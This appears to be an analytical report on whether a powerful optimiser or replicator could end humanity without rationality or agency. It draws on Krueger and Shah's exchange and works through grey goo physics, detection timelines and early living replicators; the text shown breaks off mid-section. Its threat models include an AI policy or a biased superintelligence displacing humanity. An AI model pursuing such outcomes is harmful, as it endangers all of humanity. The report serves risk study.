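# Can a powerful optimiser or replicator threaten humanity without being rational or an agent?

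## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently crippled. The best-known arguments for taking it seriously describe a machine that has goals, models the world accurately and plans around people's attempts to stop it. *Let's Talk About "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, is mostly about the thesis that AI systems tend to become more rational and goal-seeking as they become more capable. But Krueger also considers what would follow if the thesis were false, and says that AIs need not be "hyperrational" to threaten humanity.

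Krueger briefly described two scenarios. In one, an AI wipes people out roughly as grey goo would (hypothetical self-copying machines that turn living matter into more of themselves). This AI is only a policy, the machine-learning term for a rule that maps each situation to a response. It has no model of the world and no planning procedure, but it happens to be extremely well suited to Earth. In the other, people build something like a superintelligent human. It has many cognitive biases, but it is enough of an agent to outcompete people thoroughly, and it doubts that lesser intelligences matter morally. In the discussion under the post, Krueger made the stronger claim that a system need not be very rational at all, and that being a very powerful replicator or optimiser could be enough.

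Of these two imagined systems, the niche-fitted policy has no beliefs, while the biased superintelligence has many, some of them false. A reader could easily find one scenario plausible and the other silly. Assessing them requires some definitions, and several of the terms are ambiguous.

### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts such outcomes into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it. In the third, "flawed realisation", humanity reaches maturity but in a dismal form that it cannot put right. In the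 fourth, "subsequent ruination", humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

A process too weak to kill everyone might still cause an existential catastrophe if it permanently prevented civilisation from recovering. A replicator that killed 99% of people and then died out would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction takes away the whole future.

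*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions, which differ, among other things, over whether the loss is of potential or of expected value. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, which affects how his definition applies to Krueger's scenarios. If a mindless policy consumed the biosphere, no such life would remain. If a biased superintelligence displaced people, intelligent life from Earth would continue, and whether this counted as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition would depend on whether its future was desirable. Under the definition used here, the extinction of human beings is enough, so both scenarios count.

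### Rationality

*Rationality*, in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, distinguishes epistemic rationality, which concerns what is true, from instrumental rationality, which concerns what to do. In this report, rationality means both holding beliefs that fit the evidence and making choices that are consistent and serve one's goals. A person can do one without the other, as when a gambler knows the odds exactly but keeps betting the rent money.

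Philosophers also distinguish rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes from rationality as responsiveness to good reasons (Kiesewetter and Worsnip, *Structural Rationality*, 2023). Someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs is incoherent, whatever the truth about her cooking. So is someone who intends to shop today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on it. An astrologer's beliefs might be coherent, but they fail to respond to good reasons because the evidence is against them.

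If "rational" means responding properly to all the good reasons there are, then "danger without rationality" is true whatever the facts about machines. There are presumably excellent reasons against exterminating humanity, so any system that did it would be irrational by definition. Defining rationality as coherence avoids this result, because a murderer with a consistent plan is coherent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall: Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but it does not follow that Jo has any good reason to pick up the cleaver. The working definition likewise measures choices against the chooser's own goals, however horrible those are.

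The theoretical extreme of rationality is the ideal expected-utility maximiser. It gives every possible state of the world $s$ a probability $P(s)$, revises those probabilities correctly as evidence arrives, attaches a number $U(a,s)$ to the result of taking action $a$ in that state, and takes the action with the highest total

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s).$$

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with many other goals. Resources and survival are the usual examples. If more money lets a maximiser achieve more utility under most utility functions $U$, then maximisers with entirely different goals will nearly all seek money.

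Intelligence, a separate property, here means the ability to solve a wide range of problems in a wide range of settings. Psychologists have built many tests of rationality, but according to the British Psychological Society's *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, common IQ tests include none of them. A high score on one kind of test therefore doesn't measure the other trait, though the two may still be related in people. Krueger's impression was that they are loosely correlated.

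### Agency

The working definition of an agent is a system that represents the world, has goals and chooses actions for their expected effect on those goals. Some of the field's standard vocabulary also includes rationality. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook defined a "rational agent" as one that acts to achieve the best expected outcome. People who learned the subject that way may wrongly treat "agent" and "rational" as near-synonyms.

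The working definition is related to the belief-desire-intention account in philosophy. Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person's reason for acting is a desire together with a belief, and that this pair causes the action. For example, someone puts coins in a vending machine because they want a drink and believe the coins will get them one. Michael Bratman added intentions in 1987, arguing that a desire can influence what people do without settling it. An intention commits a person to a course of action until there is reason to reconsider, and it leads to further intentions about means, such as finding a machine and bringing change.

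This account has a well-known problem. Suppose a party guest intends to drop a wine glass as a distraction, and his intention makes him so nervous that the glass slips out of his hand. The right mental states caused the drop, but he didn't drop it on purpose. Philosophers have tried for decades to specify the "right way" for mental states to cause an action, but they haven't agreed on an answer. It is also unclear how far terms like "belief" and "intention" apply to machines. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that a robot may navigate a room and perform complex goal-directed tasks in it without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

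On a rival view, whether a system is an agent depends partly on the observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It then argues that checking any of these four conditions requires a prior choice that the system itself does not dictate. This is clearest for goals. An observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of 20°. Ruling out such goals as meaningless requires a further principle. One candidate, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to treat something as an agent when doing so helps to predict it. Treating a colleague as an agent is more or less the only practical way to predict what they will do, whereas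 treating a rock as one adds nothing to what physics already predicts. The paper leaves open whether intelligence requires agency, so it does not settle this report's question.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) treat agency as a profile over seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds somewhere on the reef to anchor, but it does so without planning, so it has a low profile. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a low profile. A grain of sand in the current may follow the same path as the larva, but it has none of the capacities. Chai and Railton still think the seven belong together as a "functional kind", because they work in concert when a system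 has them all.

The philosopher S. J. Beard is more sceptical and denies that agency is a natural kind (a category that reflects how the world is, not merely what interests us). Beard treats "agent" as a convenient summary of many other facts about how a system makes and carries out decisions. The summary works well when people apply it to each other but may mislead them when they apply it to AI.

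If either view is right, "must a dangerous system be an agent?" is too coarse a question, and it would be better to ask which capacities a system needs to be dangerous. Krueger's niche-fitted policy has no expectations and does not plan. It might still detect and respond to features of its surroundings, and a robot vacuum cleaner does little more than that.

### Optimisers and replicators

An optimiser is a process that reliably pushes its surroundings or its outputs towards a narrow set of outcomes, with or without goals of its own. Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) is the fullest attempt to describe optimisation without assuming an agent. Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way.

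One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, $x=1$, and repeatedly nudges $x$ down the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$, which is smallest when $x^2=2$. If somebody changes $x$ partway through, the program still arrives at 1.41421 (or at −1.41421, which is also a solution, if the new value is negative). Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were changed like this.

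A ball in a valley passes the test because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Billiard balls fail it because moving one while they are all in motion changes where they come to rest. A satellite also fails, since it stays in its new orbit after a push. Flint also excludes a rock on a beach and the cap on a bottle. They keep things as they are, but they don't bring things to that state from a wide range of starting points.

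The tree is the most useful example here. It keeps growing towards full size after losing leaves or branches, and it can sprout a new trunk if cut at the base. It has no separate part that optimises the rest. By contrast, a robot whose goal is to get a ball to the valley floor is separate from the ball it moves. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would stop a ball rolling by itself, so the system with the robot is more robust to that kind of interference. But a single flipped bit in the robot's memory might disable it or reverse its goal. Planning therefore makes a system more flexible, but it also gives an opponent a controller to attack, which an optimiser built like a tree doesn't have.

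Flint's class of optimising systems is narrower than AI systems in general, since it excludes a network that recognises faces in photographs, but broader than goal-directed agents. Flint singles it out for study because such systems could reshape the world, which is close to what Krueger had in mind. Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, is more specific about the danger. It regards agents as an especially dangerous type of optimisation process because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are *trying* to bring about the change. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* acknowledges that no formal definition has yet been accepted. Flint's definition has awkward cases, such as a program that finds a minimum by solving an equation in one step and so has almost no intermediate process to disturb. The looser working definition includes that program.

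Training a system hard towards an objective does not by itself give it goals. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier that has only learned to match its data does not. The classifier would have a preference of sorts if its makers gave one class twice the weight of another.

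A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made. Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term in the 1970s to generalise the idea of a gene, later defined it more broadly as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which includes a page in a photocopier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) lists three properties that Dawkins thought replicators have: longevity, fecundity and accuracy of copying. It also stresses that genes copy themselves only with the help of very complicated molecular machinery, and that a strand of DNA on a glass slide does nothing. How far a replicator can spread therefore depends on how much suitable machinery it can reach or carry with it.

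Selection can act on replicators that vary. It is the spread of variants that get copied or kept more often than others, and it involves no foresight.

### Six examples

The table applies these definitions to six cases.

| | Optimiser | Replicator | Agent | Beliefs fit the evidence | Choices serve its goals | Instrumental goals | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | Has none | Makes none | No | None |
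| Virus | Yes, inside a host | Yes, with the host's machinery | No | Has none | Makes none | No | None |
| Natural selection | Yes | No, it acts on replicators | No | Has none | Makes none | No | Disputable |
| Route planner | Yes, in its outputs | No | No | Mostly | Serves the user's goals | No | Narrow |
| Human | Partly | Not strictly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Broad |
| Ideal expected-utility maximiser | Yes | Only if copies serve its goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | For most goals | Not guaranteed |

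Several of these are judgement calls. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to Krueger, offered Google Maps as an example of a system that is clearly useful but not goal-directed. It searches a huge number of routes and returns a very good one, but it has no goal of getting the driver to the destination. However, Google Maps and a driver who follows its directions together behave as an optimising system in Flint's sense, because after a missed turn the planner finds another route and the car still gets there.

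Humans do not fully qualify as replicators. Sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes, so a child is not a copy of either parent, and Dawkins held that organisms are not replicators at all. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, which looks like solving problems, but whether to call that intelligence is a matter of taste.

The bottom right-hand cell may surprise people, but perfect rationality does not guarantee power, or even much intelligence. A thermostat that always reads the temperature correctly and responds correctly is arguably more rational, within that narrow domain, than any human being. A perfect maximiser that can only press two buttons is no great threat unless pressing one of them does something dangerous.

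### Three claims in one question

A large and fast enough asteroid could end humanity with none of these traits, though Bostrom concludes that extinction by such natural causes is extremely unlikely within a century. The interesting question is whether there is a credible way for a mindless replicator or optimiser, especially one that people build, to end humanity.

That question contains three claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

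- Danger without rationality: a system could cause an existential catastrophe although its beliefs or choices are badly flawed, or although it has no beliefs and makes no choices.
- Danger without agency: a system could do it without representing the world, having goals and choosing actions to further them.
- Danger without intelligence: a system could do it without being able to solve a wide range of problems.

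Krueger's biased superintelligence is a highly intelligent agent, so it bears only on whether danger requires rationality. A virus that could kill everyone would establish all three claims. Systems such as a language model that has only learned to predict human text fall between these cases. Bengio and colleagues count such a model as having no goals, but its predictions might be extremely accurate, and it might be able to work out how to do almost anything. If it caused a catastrophe, that would show that danger does not require agency, but danger might still require intelligence and accurate beliefs.

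The claim about agency concerns the dangerous system itself. A nuclear weapon is not an agent, but the people who launch it are, so a catastrophe that people plan and carry out with such a tool supports the claim only in a weak sense.

Some of this disagreement is certainly about words. Shah was puzzled by the suggestion that a powerful replicator or optimiser might not be rational, because Shah used "rational" to mean something like "competently goal-directed". Krueger then offered the example of an AI that looks only a million years ahead but has no other limitation. Krueger thought there might be a sense in which this system is irrational, for example because its preferences at different times conflict, even though it pursues its goals extremely well. Shah replied that a superintelligent system of that kind sounded both rational and competently goal-directed. Krueger asked about a horizon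 of a hundred-millionth of a second, or of zero. Shah answered that a system with a horizon of zero is basically a rock, but that one with the tiny horizon is still rational and merely has strange preferences. Shah then realised that Krueger meant a horizon that keeps moving forward, so that the system now cares about the next five seconds, and two seconds later cares about the five seconds after that. Shah agreed that this system was less rational, and also less competently goal-directed.

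On Shah's reading of "rational", the biased superintelligence is rational enough because it achieves its goals, so it is not an example of danger without rationality. On a stricter reading, any inconsistency makes an agent irrational. The superintelligence is then an example, but so is every powerful human, which makes the claim too easy to establish to be worth much. People who disagree about which reading to use can still agree about what the machine would do.

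An even looser reading would count a system as competently goal-directed whenever it reliably produces some result. Even grey goo would then qualify, since it behaves as if its goal were to make more goo, and no catastrophe could refute the claim that danger requires rationality. The working definition falls between these extremes. It requires actual beliefs and choices, but allows for degrees.

Definitions can't settle whether a process without a world model or a plan could spread despite all human efforts to stop it. Shah doubted that this possibility deserved much effort until someone named a specific replicator that is likely to exist. Grey goo is the best-known candidate.

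## Could mindless machines that copy themselves consume the living world?

The theory of self-copying machines predates the fear of them by several decades. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to design machines complex enough to solve hard scientific problems. Living things interested him because they reproduce and sometimes become more complex over the generations. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the version of a self-copying machine that he presented in lectures in 1948 and 1949. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts with a tape of instructions. It picks up a part and checks whether it is the one the tape calls for. If so, it attaches the part to those already assembled, and if not, it throws the part back. When the second machine is complete, the first copies its own tape onto the second's blank tape and switches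 the new machine on.

Von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself using a description of itself stored on a tape, as *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, explains. A building unit reads the tape as instructions, and a copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it. Because the copying unit doesn't need a description of the tape, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

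Von Neumann's machine is a replicator with no goals and no understanding of what it builds. However, it needs ready-made parts from its surroundings, and von Neumann put off the question of energy and died in 1957 without completing the design. Materials and energy are the issues that matter most for grey goo.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler applied the idea at the scale of molecules in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined an "assembler", a device that builds things by placing molecules one at a time, and a replicator made from several assemblers and a simple computer. His estimate of the replicator's speed, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, allows it a generous billion atoms. Placing a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds. One replicator in a bottle of suitable chemicals would become more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. With enough chemicals,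 the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the bottle would run out long before then.

Drexler then considered how tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that didn't need a bottle might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The name "grey goo" was meant to stress that such replicators could be superior in the evolutionary sense and still be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass.

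### Eighty-two doublings

Krueger used the same arithmetic to defend the claim that a powerful replicator need not be rational. Krueger imagined a grey goo that could use any matter on Earth and doubled every minute. Any appreciable amount would almost certainly consume the planet in less than a day, though Krueger added that transport and the goo's initial distribution posed "important problems".

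Suppose that the appreciable quantity is one kilogram. The Earth has a mass of about $6\times10^{24}$ kg, so the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\left(6\times10^{24}\right)\approx 82.$$

At one doubling a minute, 82 doublings would take an hour and 22 minutes. Starting from a single machine the size of a very small cell would add about 59 doublings, bringing the total to less than two and a half hours. Ten minutes before the end, the goo would make up only about a thousandth of the planet.

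This calculation assumes that food is always within reach and that growth takes no energy. To cross the Earth's surface in 82 minutes, the goo would have to travel at about 4 km per second, roughly twelve times the speed of sound. The energy problem is far worse. If building a kilogram of goo releases 100 million joules (100 MJ) of waste heat, a figure explained below, the last doubling would give off heat more than ten thousand times as fast as the Sun does.

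Ordinary rock could not supply that energy. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first detailed study of the physical limits ("ecophagy" means eating the environment). Freitas estimated that natural radioactivity provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre of rock, whereas designs for microscopic robots need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Machines that built themselves from surface rock could use sunlight instead, but the supply of sunlight doesn't grow as the machines multiply. Even if they covered all the land, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of living things.

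So Krueger's planet-eater is physically impossible by an enormous margin. But a replicator would not need to eat the whole planet to cause human extinction. The biosphere has less than a billionth of the Earth's mass and supplies both carbon and fuel, so Freitas concentrated on machines that feed on living matter.

### Freitas's two hours

Freitas began by ignoring every limit except the food supply. If a population of machines has mass $M_0$ at the start and always grows in proportion to its size, its mass after time $t$ is

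$$M(t)=M_0\,e^{t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the copying time. The smallest plausible machine would have about 70 million atoms and a mass of $1.7\times10^{-18}$ kg, about the same as the smallest cells thought able to live independently. Freitas assumed mechanical arms that each place about a million molecules per second, which suggests a copying time of around 100 seconds. The biosphere contains about $1.1\times10^{15}$ kg of carbon, and Freitas took the final mass of carbon-rich goo to be close to that, at $1.2\times10^{15}$ kg. The time needed is then

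$$t=\tau\ln\frac{M}{M_0}=100\times\ln\frac{1.2\times10^{15}}{1.7\times10^{-18}}\approx 7{,}600\text{ seconds},$$

or a little over two hours.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that each new component starts work as soon as it is finished, so the population grows 2.7-fold, rather than twofold, every 100 seconds. If a machine has to be complete before it can start copying itself, as Freitas thought more practical, the goo needs 109 doublings, which take about three hours. A tenfold error in the size of the biosphere would change the two-hour answer by less than four minutes. An error in the copying time matters much more, because the total time is proportional to it. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and at that rate 109 doublings would take between 27 and 36 hours. Real bacteria fall far short of this, partly because each kind can digest only certain foods.

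Freitas then considered physical limits on how fast the machines could spread. Tiny machines drifting in the air would move at about wind speed, roughly 10 metres per second, so from a single site they would need at least three or four weeks to reach the far side of the world. A population that can grow only along its outer edge also stops growing exponentially. Freitas did not think distance alone ruled out rapid conversion, because machines spreading from many sites at once would have less ground to cover.

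Scarce elements could also slow the machines down. Existing designs on paper were between 3.7% and 8% sulphur by weight, but the human body is only about 0.2% sulphur. A machine built to the design with the most sulphur would have to process about 41 times its own weight in living matter to get enough of it, and its copying time could rise by the same factor. If copying otherwise took 100 seconds, the time needed to consume the living world would then rise from two hours to more than three days. A designer could probably reduce this problem by choosing other materials.

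Energy also limits how much living matter the goo could convert into machines. It would have plenty of fuel to begin with, because vegetation on land holds about ten times as much chemical energy per square metre as bright sunlight delivers in an eight-hour day. However, diamond-like machines store more energy than the living matter they replace, so the goo would probably have to burn some of the carbon to build machines from the rest, which would still destroy the organisms.

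Very slow goo would also have to outpace regrowth. Freitas estimated that plants and other organisms could replace between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year.

### Waste heat

Freitas considered heat a tighter limit than any of these. A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it receives. If the goo gives off heat at a rate $P_{\text{goo}}$ and the Sun supplies $P_{\text{sun}}$, then

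$$P_{\text{goo}}+P_{\text{sun}}=4\pi R^2\varepsilon\sigma T^4.$$

Here $R$ is the Earth's radius, $T$ is its surface temperature in kelvins, $\sigma$ is a physical constant, and $\varepsilon$ measures how readily the surface radiates. Freitas left out the greenhouse effect, so the calculated surface temperature without any goo is about 281 K (8°C). Warming the surface by about 4°C, to 285 K, takes an extra $10^{16}$ watts. Freitas thought climate monitoring would immediately detect a warming of roughly this size.

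The remaining assumption is the 100 MJ of waste heat per kilogram, which is Drexler's estimate for chemical processes not designed to save energy. For the whole biosphere, this comes to $5\times10^{23}$ joules. Releasing that much heat at $10^{16}$ watts takes $5\times10^7$ seconds, or about 20 months. If the planet is allowed to warm to 300 K, the time falls to about four months.

Freitas gave 20 months as the time for the entire conversion, but that figure covers only the final doubling. Once heat limits growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the total is about twice the length of the last doubling. On Freitas's assumptions, a conversion that never warmed the planet by more than 4°C would therefore take more than three years. Freitas did include this factor of two in the 300 K case, where the published total is about seven months.

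A second, larger problem works in the other direction. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release about $10^{23}$ joules, a fifth of the heat assumed here. Sunlight can't make up the difference, because the equation already counts all of it as heat. If the last doubling used up half of all living matter, it would release at most $5\times10^{22}$ joules. The planet could shed that in about two months without warming by more than 4°C, and the whole heat-limited phase would last about four months. The published 20 months is therefore about five times as long as it should be, even after the first correction.

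The figure also depends on how efficient the machines are. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that Freitas's own estimate for plants was only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. He thought it odd to assume that advanced nanotechnology would be less efficient than grass. At 10 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

Finney also found the slow scenario absurd as a strategy, because people would notice that New York had disappeared long before they noticed a change in the average global temperature. Freitas described the slow pace as the best one for a population trying to avoid early detection, but a mindless replicator has no such aim, and physics doesn't limit it to 4°C of warming. It would spread slowly only if somebody had designed it to, or if it happened to copy itself slowly. A fast copier would keep going until it ran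 out of food or became too hot to function.

### How much warning would there be?

Freitas concluded that every scenario in the paper appeared to allow early detection. Fast goo would be detectable by its heat. Slow goo would take years, and people could find it by sampling soil, sea and air. Freitas recommended constant infrared surveillance from satellites, research into defences, and an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging artificial life in non-biological hardware.

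A day after the first criticism, Finney replied to a defender of the paper who had argued that existing sensors could find very small hot spots. Finney supposed that goo was already growing in many places, each too small to stand out. By the time the planet's average temperature had risen by 4°C, the goo would have converted only about a millionth of the biosphere. Finney calculated that about 70 times as much goo would bring the surface to the boiling point of water. That would take six to seven doublings, which is "a matter of minutes" if each takes 100 seconds.

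Finney rounded a ratio from 0.81 to 0.80, which nearly halved the calculated heat from the goo at the lower temperature, because that heat is a small difference between two large numbers. Freitas's equation gives about $10^{16}$ watts at 285 K and $3.7\times10^{17}$ watts at 373 K, a ratio of about 37, or a little over five doublings. Correcting the error therefore leaves even less time than Finney thought.

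But the equation gives a planet's eventual temperature, which takes time to reach. In those five doublings, the goo would release enough heat to warm the atmosphere by about a hundredth of a degree. Burning the entire biosphere would warm a well-mixed atmosphere by only about 20°C, so the goo could not boil the whole planet. The vegetation could get much hotter, because air near the ground carries heat away poorly. Freitas calculated that if the heat stayed in the goo and the organisms it was eating, it could in principle raise their temperature by thousands of degrees. Enough heat to boil them would build up after roughly six more doublings.

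The delay weakens Finney's timetable a little and the case for detection more. If fast-growing goo can kill the vegetation with its heat before the global average has changed, that average can't serve as an alarm, and any warning would have to come from local hot spots or direct sampling. On these assumptions, people would have perhaps 15 minutes between the goo's heat becoming significant on a planetary scale and becoming lethal to plants.

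In another of Freitas's scenarios, which also leaves little time to respond, airborne machines run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. They would go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which instruments could detect, to blocking all of it in about 3.5 hours. Their growth would then stop being exponential, since extra machines would only shade one another. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon, and Freitas expected defenders to catch up during this period.

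The proposed defence against them is a net of extremely fine mesh around the whole Earth, carried by about 88,000 tonnes of tiny robots. It would take about a day to sweep the atmosphere once. For machines that attack organisms from inside, Freitas sketched a force of $10^{21}$ robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney objected that such a defence would be among the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable, while the goo in the paper was less efficient than green plants. To stop the goo, people would have to build the defence and put it in place before the goo appeared.

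Freitas favoured the defenders because they can stockpile machines beforehand, their machines need not put effort into reproduction, and destroying a complex device is usually easier than building one. These advantages are real, but they all depend on preparation. Peter McCluskey (2000), in another online discussion of the paper, noted that people often detect wildfires and invasions early and still fail to prevent great damage. He also argued that heat limits how fast the goo can convert living things, not how fast it can kill them. A machine that turned a tenth of the local biomass into copies and cut up the rest might spread about ten times faster than Freitas's analysis suggested.

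The heat limit therefore rules out the two-hour conversion of the biosphere for any design with realistic energy use, but it does not guarantee a warning that anyone could act on. If such machines existed, the danger would depend mainly on whether the defences were already in place.

### Would anyone build it?

Freitas thought that machines able to eat the whole biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". Their designers would have to make them able to digest every kind of living tissue, find energy, tolerate the weather and copy themselves accurately, all at once. He expected such machines only after a long and deliberate effort, or from experiments intended to evolve artificial life. Grey goo would therefore probably need an agent to invent it, even though it would not need one to spread.

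This makes grey goo a weaker example of danger without agency. The catastrophe itself would be mindless, because the goo would keep spreading whatever its designers intended and without anyone steering it, but its ability to do so would have come from somebody's planning. Shah argued similarly that researchers are trying hard to make AI systems intelligent, not to make them replicate as fast as possible, so intelligence seems to be the main thing to worry about. Krueger replied that open-ended AI systems operating in the real world might create replicators by accident or out of indifference, and that people might not notice fast enough, but gave no example of how this would happen.

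An incomplete replicator is much safer than a complete one. Engineers use "closure" for the share of its own needs that a replicating system can meet by itself. As Freitas and Merkle explain, a system with closure $C$ can multiply the output of a given amount of outside help by

$$A=\frac{1}{1-C}.$$

At 90% closure the output is ten times as great, which is valuable to a manufacturer, but growth still stops when the outside help does. The formula gives unlimited growth only at 100%. A builder can therefore make a replicating factory safe by leaving out something essential, such as a power source, a special ingredient or the instructions, which an operator can send remotely. Drexler compared such a factory to a blacksmith's tools, which a blacksmith can use to make a second set but which can do nothing by themselves.

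By 2004 Drexler no longer thought grey goo was worth worrying about. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturers had no need for small free-roaming replicators because a desktop factory with fixed machinery would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) concluded that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering and called the scenario "an obsolete distraction".

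Drexler stated that no physical law forbids runaway replication. The argument against it concerns commercial incentives, so it covers accidents during ordinary manufacturing but not deliberate attempts to build a weapon. Drexler considered deliberate misuse of nanotechnology the main danger, and in hindsight wished for a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which implies that an agent is responsible.

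The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that such machines could not exist. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he wrote that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many atoms at once. The tools would be made of atoms too, so there would not be room for enough of them ("fat fingers"), and atoms would stick to the tools instead of releasing in the right place ("sticky fingers"). Drexler replied, in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, which he had founded, that assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules in position, and the molecules would then react. Drexler and several colleagues had already cited the ribosome, the structure in every living cell that builds proteins, as a molecular machine that has neither problem.

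Drexler and Smalley continued their dispute in the chemists' magazine C&EN in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that biology can make wood and bone this way but not steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would work without water or enzymes. In a June 2004 letter, included in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he said that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water. The New Atlantis (2004) likewise judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's proposals.

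Failure to refute a design is weak evidence that it can be built, so this gives Drexler little support. Smalley's fallback position, that complex molecular machines can work only in water, matters more for grey goo. If it is correct, it rules out diamond-like goo but not every dangerous replicator, because cells already copy themselves in water. The ribosome shows that molecular construction is possible, but not that one machine could digest everything alive.

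Existing technology is still far from what either man wrote about. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson made simple physical devices that copied an arrangement of parts, but only when supplied with the right parts. Programmers first ran a simplified version of one of von Neumann's designs in 1995, as a pattern on a grid inside a computer. Scanning tunnelling microscopes can move individual molecules, but they are large laboratory instruments and do not copy themselves. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an artificial machine that, like living things, gathers its own raw materials and energy in the open and builds a complete copy of itself.

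## Why have living replicators not wiped us out?

Most living things copy themselves in the wild without having a mind. They have had billions of years to produce something that kills everything else, so their history is the closest thing we have to a test of whether a mindless replicator could do so.

### The worst cases

Cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight and give off oxygen as waste, transformed the atmosphere. Early life evolved with almost no oxygen. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (2021) puts the early level below 0.016% of today's, and perhaps as low as 0.001%. Oxygen became a permanent part of the air around 2.4 billion years ago, during the Great Oxidation Event. By 2.1 billion years ago it had reached 1% to 5% of today's level, according to *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue*. Oxygen damages the molecules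 of organisms that have no defence against it, and a large part of life at the time had none.

The number of them it killed is much less certain. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* (2022) calls the resulting extinction one of the most disastrous biological events the planet has known. But it also says oxygen shot up to roughly its present level, which conflicts with the 1% to 5% above. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* (2024) says only that researchers think oxygen caused large-scale extinction. Rocks preserve good chemical evidence of the oxygen, but microbes rarely leave fossils, so nobody can count how many died. Some indirect evidence comes from a modern site whose chemistry resembles the early Earth's, where microbes are far more diverse in the oxygen-free part than in the water exposed to air.

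The change was also extremely slow. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* (2025) dates its start to between 2.32 and 2.22 billion years ago, and cites evidence that cyanobacteria or their ancestors had been making oxygen for up to 600 million years before that. So a mindless replicator can remake a planet's atmosphere through its waste alone, but this one did it slowly enough that other organisms had time to adapt. Some, including our own ancestors, came to depend on the oxygen that had been a poison.

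A fungus that infects the skin of amphibians works much faster. In December 1996 a biologist returned to a protected forest in Central America and found frogs dying, although the weather was good and the habitat intact. *Witnessing extinction in real time* identifies the cause as a chytrid, a microscopic fungus that researchers also found in dying Australian frogs. In the best-known estimate of the damage, published in *Science* in 2019, Ben Scheele and colleagues concluded that the fungus had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which they presumed extinct.

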